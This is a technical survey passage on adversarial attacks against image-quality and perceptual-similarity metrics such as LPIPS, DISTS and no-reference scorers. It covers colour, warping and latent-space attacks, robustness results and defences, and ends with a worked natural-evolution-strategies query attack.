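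Gushchin and colleagues ran cAdv on seven no-reference metrics. The attack preserves lightness, so their SSIM limit would barely restrict it if they computed SSIM in greyscale.

AdvCF adjusts colour curves, a standard tool in photo-editing software. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, introduced the method for classifiers. They call it ACE, but studies of quality metrics usually call it AdvCF. A curve turns each old pixel value v, on a scale from 0 to 1, into a new one. It consists of K straight pieces of equal width, and the setting θₖ is the amount by which the curve rises over piece k. For a value in piece k,

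F(v) = θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (Kv − (k − 1)) · θₖ

If every θ is 1/K, the curve is a straight line and the image stays the same. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes a penalty that grows with the distance of each θ from 1/K, which keeps the attack from changing the image too much.

For example, a red curve might have four pieces that rise by 0.25, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.15. A red value of 0.6 falls in the third piece and becomes 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.67. On a scale of 0 to 255, the value rises from 153 to 171, well beyond the l∞ limits in the previous section. The curve changes equal values equally wherever they occur in the image, so it can't add noise and, unlike cAdv, it can't recolour a blue car without also recolouring a sky of exactly the same blue.

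In *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) say the main advantage of their colour filter, AdvCF, is that its parameters define which changes are possible. Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024) ran AdvCF on the Linearity, META-IQA and SPAQ metrics in *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics*.

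A recolouring attack doesn't require a gradient. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) divides a picture into regions and tries random colours. In regions where odd colours would stand out, such as sky and vegetation, it uses only colours that people find natural, but elsewhere it can use any colour. It attacked classifiers, but the same trial and error would work on any metric that returns a score.

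### Bending the image

stAdv, which Chaowei Xiao and colleagues published in 2018, moves pixels instead of recolouring them. A flow field gives every pixel a horizontal displacement u and a vertical displacement v, and the new image copies its colours from the displaced positions:

x′(i, j) = x(i + u, j + v)

The displaced position usually falls between pixels, so the attack blends the four nearest ones, using the same displacement for red, green and blue. Blending makes the result vary smoothly with u and v, so the attack can use gradients to adjust them. A penalty on differences between neighbouring displacements makes nearby pixels move together, so straight lines bend gently instead of breaking up.

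Moving pixels slightly is a reasonable way to fool a classifier, since a slightly distorted picture of a cat still shows a cat. With a quality metric, the complication is that moving pixels can change sharpness. Suppose the brightness across a soft edge runs 0, 51, 102, 153, 204, 255. If the middle four pixels copy from positions half a pixel or one pixel further from the edge's centre, the brightness becomes 0, 25.5, 51, 204, 229.5, 255. The largest step grows from 51 levels to 153, although no pixel copied from more than one pixel away. Some photo-editing filters sharpen pictures this way, and a sharper picture may deserve a higher score. Displacements can also reduce sharpness, as when a half-pixel shift turns stripes of alternating black and white pixels into uniform grey.

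Gushchin and colleagues ran stAdv on the same seven metrics as cAdv. Ghildyal and Liu ran it on similarity metrics, which the next section covers.

### Editing a compressed version of the image

An attacker can also use a generative model as the transformation. Many of these models have an encoder, which compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers called a latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into an image. The attacker changes the latent and decodes it. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, represents each block of 8 × 8 pixels with four numbers, so changing one of them affects a patch of the picture. Because the decoder learned to produce plausible images, the change tends to look like altered texture or detail instead of noise.

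An unrestricted attack can also alter what the picture shows, which a colour curve can't do. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, accept that an unrestricted attack must preserve the original's meaning, but they define meaning broadly. Their attack produces new pictures of, say, one particular corgi in different poses and places. A classifier that fails to recognise the dog has made an error. But a quality metric scores the picture itself, and the new picture may differ in quality from the original, so a difference between their scores doesn't show that the metric is wrong unless people have rated the new picture.

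### Can a visible change be an attack?

Most attacks in the earlier sections rely on changes that viewers can't see, so the quality can't have changed. Visible changes can also show that a metric is wrong, if its score changes even though the picture shows the same content and viewers would rate its quality the same. This is true however large the change in the pixels, so restricting attacks to small norms would miss such errors.

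It is easy to accept that a colour filter leaves an image's content unchanged, but much less certain that people would still give the image the same rating. Research on classifiers offers little help here because it tests whether images look natural. The conference version of *ColorFool* calls a change unnoticeable if viewers see the same shapes in the same arrangement and the colours look natural. A dull photo and a vivid one can both meet this definition, yet people may rate them differently.

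Bhattad and colleagues tested realism with 598 online participants. Each saw an original and its attacked version for three seconds and chose the realistic one. If participants could not tell the two apart, they would choose the attacked image half the time. They chose it 42.7% of the time when cAdv took its hints from one cluster, 47.6% when cAdv used all eight, and 47.0% for stAdv. These are good results for realism, but participants did not judge which image had the higher quality.

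Shamsabadi and colleagues assessed the quality of their recoloured images with NIMA, one of the no-reference metrics in the 2024 robustness benchmark. This is a sensible check for an attack on a classifier, but it would be nearly circular for an attack on a quality metric, because another metric may respond to colour in the same mistaken way as the one under attack.

Ratings might also change because the filter improves the photo. Zhao and colleagues describe it as enhancing images, and they borrow it from ordinary photo editing, where people use such filters because they expect others to prefer the result. If AdvCF raises a score this way, the metric has worked correctly.

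The problem largely disappears if the attacker lowers the score. When a filter makes a photo more attractive but lowers its score, the improvement adds to the metric's error. In most metric studies in this area, however, the attack raises the score, so an improvement in the photo makes the metric's error smaller.

### A saturated sunset

For example, an attacker might recolour a photo of a sunset with deeper reds and oranges, raising a metric's score by 20 points out of 100. The change would be obvious beside the original, but someone who saw only the new version would have no reason to suspect it, because real sunsets vary so much in colour.

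Let h be the average viewer rating, on the same scale as the metric. The error that the attack adds is

(f(x′) − f(x)) − (h(x′) − h(x))

If the metric's score rises by 20 points and viewers also rate the new version 20 points higher, the error is zero and there has been no attack in any useful sense. The error is 8 points if viewers' ratings rise by 12, 20 if their ratings stay the same, and 28 if they find the colours garish and take off 8. Reporting only the 20-point gain would make all these cases look equally successful.

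The red curve from the earlier example could raise or lower ratings, because it deepens the middle tones but flattens the highlights. Two bands of cloud with red values of 230 and 250 end up at 240 and 252, so the difference between them shrinks from 20 levels to 12. Some viewers will enjoy the richer sky, and others will miss the detail in the clouds.

Viewers' ratings also depend on the question they are asked. "How good is this picture?" calls for a judgement of taste, "how distorted is it?" may not, and "how faithful is it to the original?" would lower the recoloured image's rating even if everybody liked it. A fair test of a no-reference metric should use the same question and scale as the ratings the metric was trained on. It should also show each version without the other, ideally to different people, because the metric is not given the original either.

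A study of this kind needs many viewers because it has to show that two ratings are the same, and a small study will usually find no difference whether or not one exists. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 7.6 points with 30 viewers for each version, which is too wide to conclude much in the sunset example. With 100 viewers for each version, it is about 4.2 points. Averaging over many photos would narrow the margin for the attack as a whole, but not for a particular sunset.

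The study should also include a control that applies filters of similar strength without optimising them against the metric. If random saturation raises the score as much as the attack does, the metric gives higher scores to saturated pictures in general. That may still be a fault, but finding it doesn't require an adversarial search.

The largest relevant human study, *Adversarial Purification for No-Reference Image-Quality Metrics* (Gushchin, Antsiferova and Vatolin, 2025), collected 72,425 answers from 2,897 people. It is the journal version of the 2024 study that ran AdvCF. The two images in each pair came from the same photo and the same attack and differed only in the defence, so the answers rank the defences but can't show whether recolouring changed the quality.

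### Results for colour attacks, and a filter against them

AdvCF was one of the weakest of ten attacks on Linearity in the 2024 study. Gushchin and colleagues put it in the same group as MADC and SSAH, two attacks that hide their changes well but moved the scores relatively little. They describe the effect mainly through what remains after a defence processes the image, as a share of the original score:

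gain score = |f(x) − f(processed image)| / f(x)

They also designed a defence specifically for AdvCF, because methods that remove noise have nothing to remove from a smoothly recoloured photo. This defence, the FCN filter, is a network of three convolutional layers with 64, 16 and 3 filters that takes in the attacked image and returns one of the same size. They attacked 200 photos with AdvCF, used 160 to train the network to recover the originals, and used the other 40 to select the best version by SSIM. The table compares the filter with two simple alternatives, mirroring the image and cropping it at random.

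| Attack on Linearity | Gain score with FCN filter | With mirroring | With cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| AdvCF | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.056 |
| FGSM and its variants | 0.57 | 0.088 | 0.32 |

The FCN filter had the lowest gain score of the 16 defences against AdvCF, and its score of 0.040 is almost the same as its effect on unattacked images. But mirroring scored only slightly higher, and it doesn't change colours. If AdvCF's colour changes had moved the scores a lot, mirrored images should have kept most of that shift. The filter's score was probably low because AdvCF moved Linearity by only around 5%, which left little to repair. Against FGSM and its variants, the filter left an error of 57%.

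The filter's success is surprising because a vivid sunset could be an attacked photo or an unaltered one. The network can only learn which colour changes AdvCF typically makes and reverse them, so it may dull unattacked photos with similar colours. On unattacked images the average harm was small, and Linearity's scores before and after filtering had an SROCC as high as 0.97. The average could still hide serious damage to a few photos, such as sunsets. A different photo collection would also provide a stronger test, since the training and test photos both came from the NIPS 2017 collection.

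In their later benchmark, Gushchin and colleagues describe the FCN filter as a defence against cAdv, although the network was trained on AdvCF images. AdvCF applies the same curves across a whole picture, so one opposite adjustment can roughly undo them. But cAdv can turn a red umbrella green without changing the grass, and no filter can recover the umbrella's original colour from the altered image.

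The benchmark's tables average the filter's results over all 14 attacks, only one of which changes colour, so they don't show how well it handles cAdv. The average SROCC between the metrics' scores and the MOS was 0.537 with the filter and 0.453 with no defence. When the attacks could also compute gradients through the defence, the filter's SROCC fell to 0.177, the lowest of any defence of its type. This isn't surprising, because it is easy to compute gradients through a three-layer network.

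### Query attacks in a diffusion model's latent space

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, combined latent editing with query attacks. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in steps, and theirs, Stable Diffusion 2.0, worked in 20 steps. Their attack needs only the target's output scores:

1. The encoder turns the image into a latent. The attack then runs the last five denoising steps backwards, which makes the latent noisy in a way that the model can reverse.
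2. A query method changes the noisy latent. No number in it may move by more than 0.1.
3. The model removes one step's worth of noise, and the query method changes the result again under the same limit.
4. After five such rounds, the decoder turns the latent back into an image.

The query method makes six changes with up to 60 or 120 queries each, so it uses at most 360 or 720 queries per image. Chen and colleagues tried six query methods, including NES, SimBA and Square. All the targets were classifiers. The eleven main targets had an average accuracy of 89.4% on the unattacked images.

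The table compares some of these attacks with transfer attacks, which use other classifiers to prepare images. DISTS measures the distance from the clean image, so lower values mean a closer match.

| Attack | Classifiers' average accuracy | DISTS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES in latent space, up to 360 queries | 24.2% | 0.119 | 23.2 dB |
| NES in latent space, up to 720 queries | 12.6% | 0.118 | 23.2 dB |
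| SimBA in latent space, up to 360 queries | 79.6% | 0.085 | 24.5 dB |
| DiffAttack (transfer) | 39.4% | 0.155 | 22.5 dB |
| APA-GC (transfer) | 17.7% | 0.203 | 21.1 dB |
| NatADiff (transfer) | 34.3% | 0.410 | 9.1 dB |

The latent query attacks had DISTS distances of 0.085 to 0.148, compared with 0.155 to 0.410 for the transfer attacks. Two attacks exaggerate this contrast. SimBA had the smallest distance, 0.085, but left the classifiers right about four times in five. NatADiff, which had the largest, creates a new image from a class label and so has no original to stay close to. Still, NES with 720 queries lowered classifier accuracy more than the strongest transfer attack, APA-GC, and had a smaller distance.

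Those figures are for attacks without guidance, an optional addition that also steers the denoising. One form of guidance pushes the image towards the classifier's second-choice label. With the stronger setting of this form, NES cut accuracy to 13.6% with about the same number of queries, but DISTS rose to 0.168. Quality metrics have no second-choice label, so this form doesn't apply to them. The other form uses queries to search for a slightly altered text prompt, which could work with any score. It reduced accuracy to 16.3% with a DISTS of 0.123, but needed nearly twice as many queries.

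The basic attack would be simple to adapt to a quality metric by replacing the classifier's output with the metric's score, but the results might be worse. Against a classifier, each round of queries stops at the first error, which keeps many of the changes small. A metric has no decision boundary, so the attack would use its whole allowance and probably move further from the original.

A PSNR of 23.2 dB is low, equivalent to a typical error of about 18 levels out of 255. Even SimBA, which barely affected the classifiers, reached only 24.5 dB, so much of the loss probably comes from encoding and decoding the image. Those steps alone could change a quality score, so a test on metrics would have to use as its baseline the score of an image that had passed through the model without an attack.

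Chen and colleagues used two no-reference metrics, NIQE and BRISQUE, which both give better images lower scores. The clean images averaged 5.64 on NIQE and 17.58 on BRISQUE, while the NES images with 360 queries averaged 5.19 and 16.98. The attacked images scored slightly better than the originals, although the attack did not target either metric. The model may have cleaned up the photos, or the metrics may have failed to detect lost detail. Viewers' ratings would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

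The attacks sometimes changed the content of images too. Chen and colleagues report that their attack largely preserved objects, poses and backgrounds and mainly altered fine textures, but these included a car's licence plate. ACA, one of the transfer attacks, added an extra aircraft to a picture.

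## Attacks on metrics that compare two images

Most of the attacks described so far target no-reference metrics. An attacker may want a full-reference metric to give too large or too small a distance between two images. For example, someone who uploads a copy of a protected picture wants a copy detector to find a large distance between the copy and the original. Much of the research concerns LPIPS, which developers widely use to train and evaluate image-processing networks.

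### How LPIPS measures distance

LPIPS compares images using a neural network for classifying photographs, such as AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet. Each layer of the network describes every position in the image with a list of numbers, called features, that respond to patterns such as edges and textures. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, multiplies every feature by a weight, and adds up the squared differences between the two images:

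d(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) · Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ˡᵢⱼ − ŷˡᵢⱼ)‖²

Here x̂ˡᵢⱼ and ŷˡᵢⱼ are the scaled lists at position (i, j) of layer l, and Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width. The weights wₗ are fitted to people's judgments of which of two distorted images looks closer to an original. The version in the section on perturbation limits omits these weights and takes the square root.

With two features and weights of 1, scaling turns the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their squared difference is 0.08. The lists (0.03, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.03) also give 0.08, because scaling discards their size. A tiny change in the features can therefore add a lot to the distance where the network responds weakly.

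An attacker can find such changes by following the gradient of the distance. For a small perturbation v, the distance from the original is about ½ · vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Random noise raises the distance in proportion to H's average eigenvalue. In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) found that the largest eigenvalue was 4,540 times the average on ten photographs, so a perturbation in the most sensitive direction raises the distance thousands of times more than random noise of the same length.

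Kettunen and colleagues also attacked LPIPS in both directions, using 30 photographs. To make the distance too large, they changed each photograph slightly to maximise its LPIPS distance from the original. With VGG as the network, this distance averaged 3.1 times the mean distance between different photographs in the set. To make the distance too small, they looked for an image as close as possible to an unrelated photograph, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no greater than that of a slightly noisy copy. In pixel values, these images were 16 times as far from the originals as the noisy copies were.

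### Rank flips

Suppose image A has an LPIPS distance of 0.10 from the reference and image B has a distance of 0.30. An attacker perturbs A so that its distance rises to 0.35. LPIPS now ranks B as closer, although people still judge A to be closer. This rank flip is a clear criterion for a successful attack on a full-reference metric, and using it avoids comparing score changes between metrics with different scales.

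Ghildyal and Liu used rank flips in 2023 for the first systematic comparison of full-reference metrics under attack. They started from the validation part of BAPPS, a dataset of 36,344 image sets, each with a reference and two distorted versions. Five people had judged each set, and Ghildyal and Liu kept the 12,227 sets on which all five agreed. They then shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels and attacked the distorted image that the metric ranked as closer, using the loss

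J = (s_other / (s_other + s) − 1)²

where s is the attacked image's distance from the reference and s_other is the other image's distance. In the example, J rises from 0.06 to 0.29, and the rank flips when it passes 0.25. J always rises with s, so its gradient has the same signs as the gradient of s. FGSM and PGD use only those signs, which explains why Ghildyal and Liu got similar results when they simply maximised s.

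FGSM could change each pixel value by up to 6.4 levels out of 255, and PGD by up to 3.8 levels over 30 steps. The one-pixel attack needed only the metric's output. The table gives the share of correct judgements that each attack flipped. It leaves out sets where the metric had disagreed with people, because flipping those judgements would correct the metric's mistake.

| Metric | Correct before attack | Flipped by FGSM | Flipped by PGD | Flipped by one pixel | Correct before and after PGD |
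|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (pixel distance) | 80% | 39% | 24% | 43% | 61% |
| SSIM | 81% | 70% | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83% | 87% | 100% | 31% | 0.1% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 20% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 77% | 88% | 66% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91% | 27% | 21% | 67% | 72% |

The two versions of LPIPS were among the most accurate metrics before the attack, but after PGD they judged only 20% and 11% of all the sets correctly. Almost all the correct judgements of WaDIQaM-FR, a neural network trained to predict quality, became wrong. DISTS was nearly as accurate as LPIPS and resisted both gradient attacks best, but changing a single pixel flipped two thirds of its judgements.

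PGD's advantage over FGSM depends on the metric. With both attacks limited to 3.8 levels, PGD flipped 78% of LPIPS (AlexNet) judgements and FGSM flipped 50%, but on L2 the two were almost equal (24% and 25%). The gradient of L2 keeps the same signs as a pixel value moves away from the reference, so recomputing it does not strengthen the attack.

Ghildyal and Liu did not show the attacked images to new viewers. They assumed people would still choose the same image because the changes were small and neither of them could see a difference. The root mean square change was 1.3 levels for PGD on LPIPS (AlexNet), so this assumption is reasonable for most images.

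The flip rate also depends heavily on the dataset. With images of 256 × 256 pixels, PGD flipped only 4% of DISTS's correct judgements on the PieAPP dataset but 87% on CLIC, a dataset of compressed images. Ghildyal and Liu suggest that the PieAPP pairs differed more in quality, since they kept only those where more than 85% of people preferred the same image. A flip rate therefore depends on how close the two images were in quality as well as on how robust the metric is.

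### From LPIPS to other metrics

Ghildyal and Liu then tested whether images that fool LPIPS (AlexNet) also fool other metrics. They first attacked LPIPS with stAdv, which moves pixels, and flipped 4,658 of its 11,303 correct judgements. They then removed images with a root mean square change above 3 levels or any visible difference, which left 2,726 sets. They also attacked these sets with PGD, alone and on top of stAdv.

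Of the metrics in the table, FSIMc compares local features such as edges, PIM-5 is a network trained on consecutive video frames, and ST-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS designed to tolerate small shifts. Each percentage after the first is a share of the target's correct judgements.

| Target metric | Correct before attack | stAdv | PGD, 10 steps | stAdv + PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
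| L2 | 77% | 4% | 5% | 9% | 8% |
| SSIM | 77% | 4% | 11% | 16% | 21% |
| FSIMc | 74% | 10% | 11% | 15% | 16% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 76% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 85% | 6% | 19% | 28% | 35% |
| DISTS | 89% | 6% | 13% | 21% | 24% |
| E-LPIPS | 90% | 21% | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| PIM-5 | 90% | 31% | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| ST-LPIPS (AlexNet) | 91% | 4% | 4% | 8% | 8% |

Ghildyal and Liu conclude that combining stAdv with PGD makes the adversarial images transfer better. The combination flipped more judgements than ten steps of PGD alone, but it also changed the images more, by an average of 2.19 levels instead of 1.28. Twenty steps of PGD alone flipped more judgements than the combination on 13 of the 18 metrics tested. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the larger perturbation.

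Learned metrics were more accurate on average, but traditional metrics such as L2 and SSIM resisted the transferred images better. This comparison favours traditional metrics, because the images were made to fool a neural network and most of the learned metrics use similar networks. When PGD attacked each metric directly, DISTS did better than L2 and SSIM. Learned metrics also make more correct judgements before any attack. After the combined attack, ST-LPIPS (AlexNet) was still correct on 83% of all 2,726 sets, compared with 70% for L2 and DISTS and 64% for SSIM.

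### Averaging over random transformations

E-LPIPS makes LPIPS harder to attack by measuring the distance many times. Each time, it applies the same random transformation T to both images, then averages the results:

d(x, y) = average over T of d_LPIPS(T(x), T(y))

The transformations shift, flip and shrink the images, swap their colour channels and change their brightness. These changes remove much of the effect of a perturbation tuned to one arrangement of pixels. Kettunen and colleagues also included more of the network's layers, randomly switched off 1% of its units, and smoothed how it combines neighbouring features.

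They attacked E-LPIPS with full knowledge of these defences. The attack that makes the distance too large raised it to 0.63 times the mean distance between different photographs, down from 3.1 times. The attack that makes the distance too small moved the images 3 times as far from the source as the noisy copy, down from 16 times. Both are big improvements, although 0.63 times the mean is still a large distance for two images that look much alike.

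E-LPIPS agreed with people on 69.2% of BAPPS judgements, compared with 68.7% for LPIPS with the same network, so the averaging didn't reduce accuracy. It does take more computing time, because each evaluation takes about 10% longer than LPIPS and Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations for a precise distance.

Similar averaging has failed to protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that LPIPS is different because an attacker has to change features throughout the network instead of only its final output. They offer no guarantee, and stAdv images made for LPIPS (AlexNet) flipped 21% of E-LPIPS's judgements in Ghildyal and Liu's test. Some of those flips may be due to chance, because E-LPIPS's results vary slightly between runs unless it averages many evaluations.

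### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a metric on attacked images. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) perturbed one of the two distorted images at each training step to make the metric's prediction as wrong as possible, then adjusted the weights wₗ, but not the AlexNet features, to reduce the error.

The R-LPIPS paper's tests showed a modest gain over LPIPS. On images distorted by neural networks, PGD with a limit of 8 levels lowered the score for agreement with people from 83.5 to 70.0 for LPIPS, and from 83.0 to 75.2 for R-LPIPS. On traditional distortions such as noise and blur, R-LPIPS scored 2 points higher than LPIPS under attack but 3.6 points lower without an attack.

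Later tests with stronger attacks found much larger losses. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) tested several metrics on BAPPS with a perturbation limit of 8 levels. The table gives the share of correct judgements. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks, and Square uses only queries. "Anchored" refers to a training method introduced in the same paper.

| Metric | No attack | FGSM | AutoAttack | Square |
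|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 74% | 26% | 14% | 51% |
| R-LPIPS | 73% | 49% | 30% | 57% |
| LPIPS, anchored | 74% | 52% | 46% | 64% |
| BiRQA | 79% | 41% | 38% | 57% |
| BiRQA, anchored | 78% | 59% | 58% | 69% |

R-LPIPS under AutoAttack is less accurate than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Only the anchored version of BiRQA stays above 50% in every column, and it is only slightly above 50% under the gradient attacks.

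BiRQA is a small full-reference metric that combines an SSIM map with maps of colour difference, texture and local detail. An attack can slightly change how good an image looks, so its old MOS may no longer be the right training target. Gushchin and colleagues address this problem, which is specific to quality metrics, with anchored training. They leave eight of the 16 images in each batch unattacked as anchors. The loss penalises the metric if an attacked image's score rises above the anchor with the next-higher MOS or falls below the one with the next-lower MOS.

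They prove a bound on the largest error E in a batch:

E ≤ a + g + R · v

where a is the largest error on an anchor, g is the largest gap in MOS between an attacked image and its neighbouring anchors, R is the range of MOS in the batch, and v is the largest ranking violation as a share of R. With a = 0.1, g = 0.25, R = 10 and v = 0.01, no error exceeds 0.45 on a ten-point scale. But v has to be measured on the attacked images themselves. The bound therefore describes how well training has gone and doesn't protect the finished metric from a new attack.

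On KADID-10k, a dataset of artificially distorted images, anchored training substantially raised BiRQA's SROCC with the MOS under new attacks, from 0.350 to 0.597 for AutoAttack and from 0.568 to 0.832 for FGSM. Without an attack, the SROCC fell from 0.954 to 0.941. Anchored training took 259 minutes, compared with 105 for standard training.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, trained the network that produces the features, not just the weights that combine them. They started from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and used the similarity of its image features as a metric. On NIGHTS, a dataset that tests similarity in properties such as pose, colour and the number of objects, adversarial training raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 87.2% to 92.3%. When they perturbed the reference image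 by up to 4 levels, accuracy was 0% for the original CLIP, 16.2% for R-LPIPS and 81.9% for the new metric.

This result is surprising because adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unattacked images. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training makes the network rely less on patterns people don't notice. It did make CLIP worse at classifying unattacked images. On BAPPS, which is closer to ordinary quality assessment, the new metric was right only 26.8% of the time under the same attack.

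### A provable bound on the distance

LipSim limits how far any perturbation can move the distance. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built it from layers that never increase the l2 distance between two inputs. If φ(x) is the list of features for image x, then

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

LipSim also scales each list to length 1 and defines the distance as d(x, y) = 1 − φ(x)·φ(y). Perturbing x changes this by [φ(x) − φ(x + δ)]·φ(y), which cannot exceed ‖δ‖₂ because φ(y) has length 1. The same reasoning guarantees a ranking of two distorted images, x₀ and x₁, if the perturbation of the reference is shorter than

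|d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)| / ‖φ(x₀) − φ(x₁)‖₂

For pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, if the distances are 0.3 and 0.1 and the denominator is 0.8, no perturbation shorter than 0.25 can flip the ranking.

The most robust version of LipSim trained to imitate DreamSim, a metric that combines three large networks, was right on 82.9% of NIGHTS judgements without an attack. It was provably right on 66.4% for perturbations up to 36/255, and on 23.5% for perturbations up to 108/255. Even a perturbation of 108/255, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by only about 0.28 on the 0–255 scale.

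LipSim did much better against actual attacks than its guarantee requires. One version was less accurate than DreamSim on unattacked images (85.6% compared with 96.2%), but perturbations up to length 1 only reduced its accuracy to 79.8%, while DreamSim's fell to 16.7%. LipSim was less robust when Croce and colleagues allowed every pixel value to change by 4 levels. Its most robust version was then right on 32.8% of judgements, and their own metric on 81.9%.

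### LPIPS and SSIM as limits on other attacks

An LPIPS limit fails when a visible change produces only a small distance. Kettunen and colleagues showed that this can happen by finding images that looked completely different from the source but had a small LPIPS distance from it. They were deliberately searching for such images, though, which is not the goal of an attack on a quality metric.

Small changes to an image can also reduce its LPIPS distance. Ghildyal and Liu reversed their attack, perturbing the less similar image until LPIPS (AlexNet) ranked it as closer, and this flipped 60% of the metric's correct rankings. An attack with an LPIPS penalty could use the same kind of change to make LPIPS understate the damage. SSIM isn't a safe substitute, because its value can vary widely at a fixed PSNR.

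A more robust metric isn't necessarily better for limiting perturbations. LipSim guarantees that a small perturbation won't produce a large distance, but this doesn't rule out a small distance for a large visible change. A metric that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would satisfy the same bound.

The same numerical limit can also allow different amounts of change under different metrics. R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances than LPIPS for the same perturbation, so a limit of 0.5 allows larger changes under R-LPIPS. In the R-LPIPS paper, Ghazanfari and colleagues used this limit with both metrics to attack classifiers that had been trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method to resist LPIPS-limited attacks. One classifier's accuracy was 9.8% under the LPIPS limit and 0.2% under the R-LPIPS limit. They conclude that R-LPIPS produces stronger attacks, but the larger changes it allowed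 could explain the difference. A fair comparison would first have viewers choose limits at which the two sets of images look equally altered.

Some recent attack papers interpret these measurements more carefully. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats a lower LPIPS or DISTS as less measured distortion, not as evidence that people can't see the change. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures because they can disagree on attacked images and attackers can fool them individually. The most useful are those that the attack didn't use as a limit or penalty.

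Harmless edits can also provide a scale for judging an attack's LPIPS score. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for an attack that changes pixel values by up to 8 levels. Light JPEG compression of the same images gives 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gives 0.074. The paper calls the perturbation small but doesn't claim it is invisible, because close inspection reveals it in a minority of images.

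## Estimating the gradient from queries with natural evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies (NES) uses only the scores returned by queries to estimate the gradient, which white-box attacks compute directly. The attacker submits randomly altered copies of an image, then combines the alterations, weighting each by its copy's score. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used NES to attack image classifiers in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), and the method needs few changes to work on a quality metric.

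### The gradient of an averaged score

NES replaces the score f(x) with its average over random shifts of the image:

F(x) = E[f(x + σu)]

Here u is a random image in which every value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shift size σ sets how far the copies lie from x, and E is the average over all possible u. Pixel values in this section run from 0 to 1 unless stated in levels out of 255.

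The average can also be written as an integral over the shifted images z = x + σu, where p is the bell-shaped density of the shifts:

F(x) = ∫ f(z) · p(z − x) dz

The original image x now appears only inside p, so differentiating F requires the gradient of p but not the gradient of f. For a normal distribution, that gradient is

∇ₓ p(z − x) = p(z − x) · (z − x) / σ²

Putting this into the integral, and replacing z − x with σu, gives

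∇F(x) = (1/σ) · E[f(x + σu) · u]

The attacker chooses u and gets f(x + σu) from a query, so they can compute the right-hand side. If copies with a brighter top-left corner tend to score higher, the estimated gradient is positive in that corner.

This is the gradient of the averaged score, which is smoother than the original. Averaging multiplies the height of a ripple with wavelength λ by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). A ripple with a wavelength of 10σ keeps 82% of its height, while one with a wavelength of 2σ keeps less than 1%. NES therefore follows the broad slope of the score, with the finest ripples smoothed out.

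### Opposite pairs

In practice, the attacker averages over a small sample of u instead of all u. The simplest version works badly because the score is much larger than the changes in it. If an image scores 60 and a shifted copy scores 60.01, the formula multiplies u by 60.01/σ, but only the 0.01 depends on the slope. The contribution from the 60 averages out only over a very large number of copies.

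Ilyas and colleagues therefore query each random shift together with its opposite:

ĝ = (1/(2nσ)) · Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

The sum runs over n pairs and uses 2n queries. If the two copies score 60.01 and 59.99, the 60 cancels and leaves a difference of 0.02. With σ = 0.001, the slope along uᵢ is 10 points per unit.

The attacker could instead query the unshifted image x once and subtract its score from all the others. This would test 100 directions with 101 queries, whereas pairs test 50 directions with 100 queries. But subtracting f(x) doesn't remove score changes common to both opposite shifts. With quality metrics, both shifted copies are noisier than x, so a good metric gives both a lower score. Subtracting one copy's score from the other's cancels this shared drop and leaves the slope.

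### The full attack

To attack a quality metric under an l∞ limit of ε, the attacker follows these steps:

1. Query the original image x. Set s = 1 to raise the score or s = −1 to lower it. Under the midpoint rule, this first score decides the direction.
2. Start from x₀ = x.
3. Draw n random images u₁, …, uₙ and query xₜ + σuᵢ and xₜ − σuᵢ for each.
4. Compute ĝ from the 2n scores.
5. Move every pixel value by the step size η: xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + s · η · sign(ĝ)). The clip keeps each value within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
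6. Query the new image and remember it if its score is the best so far.
7. Return to step 3 until the queries run out or the score reaches a chosen target.

An attack of T rounds uses 1 + T(2n + 1) queries. It is the same as the iterative white-box attack I-FGSM, except that the gradient is estimated. The attacker also has to choose a stopping point, because a metric has no class boundary.

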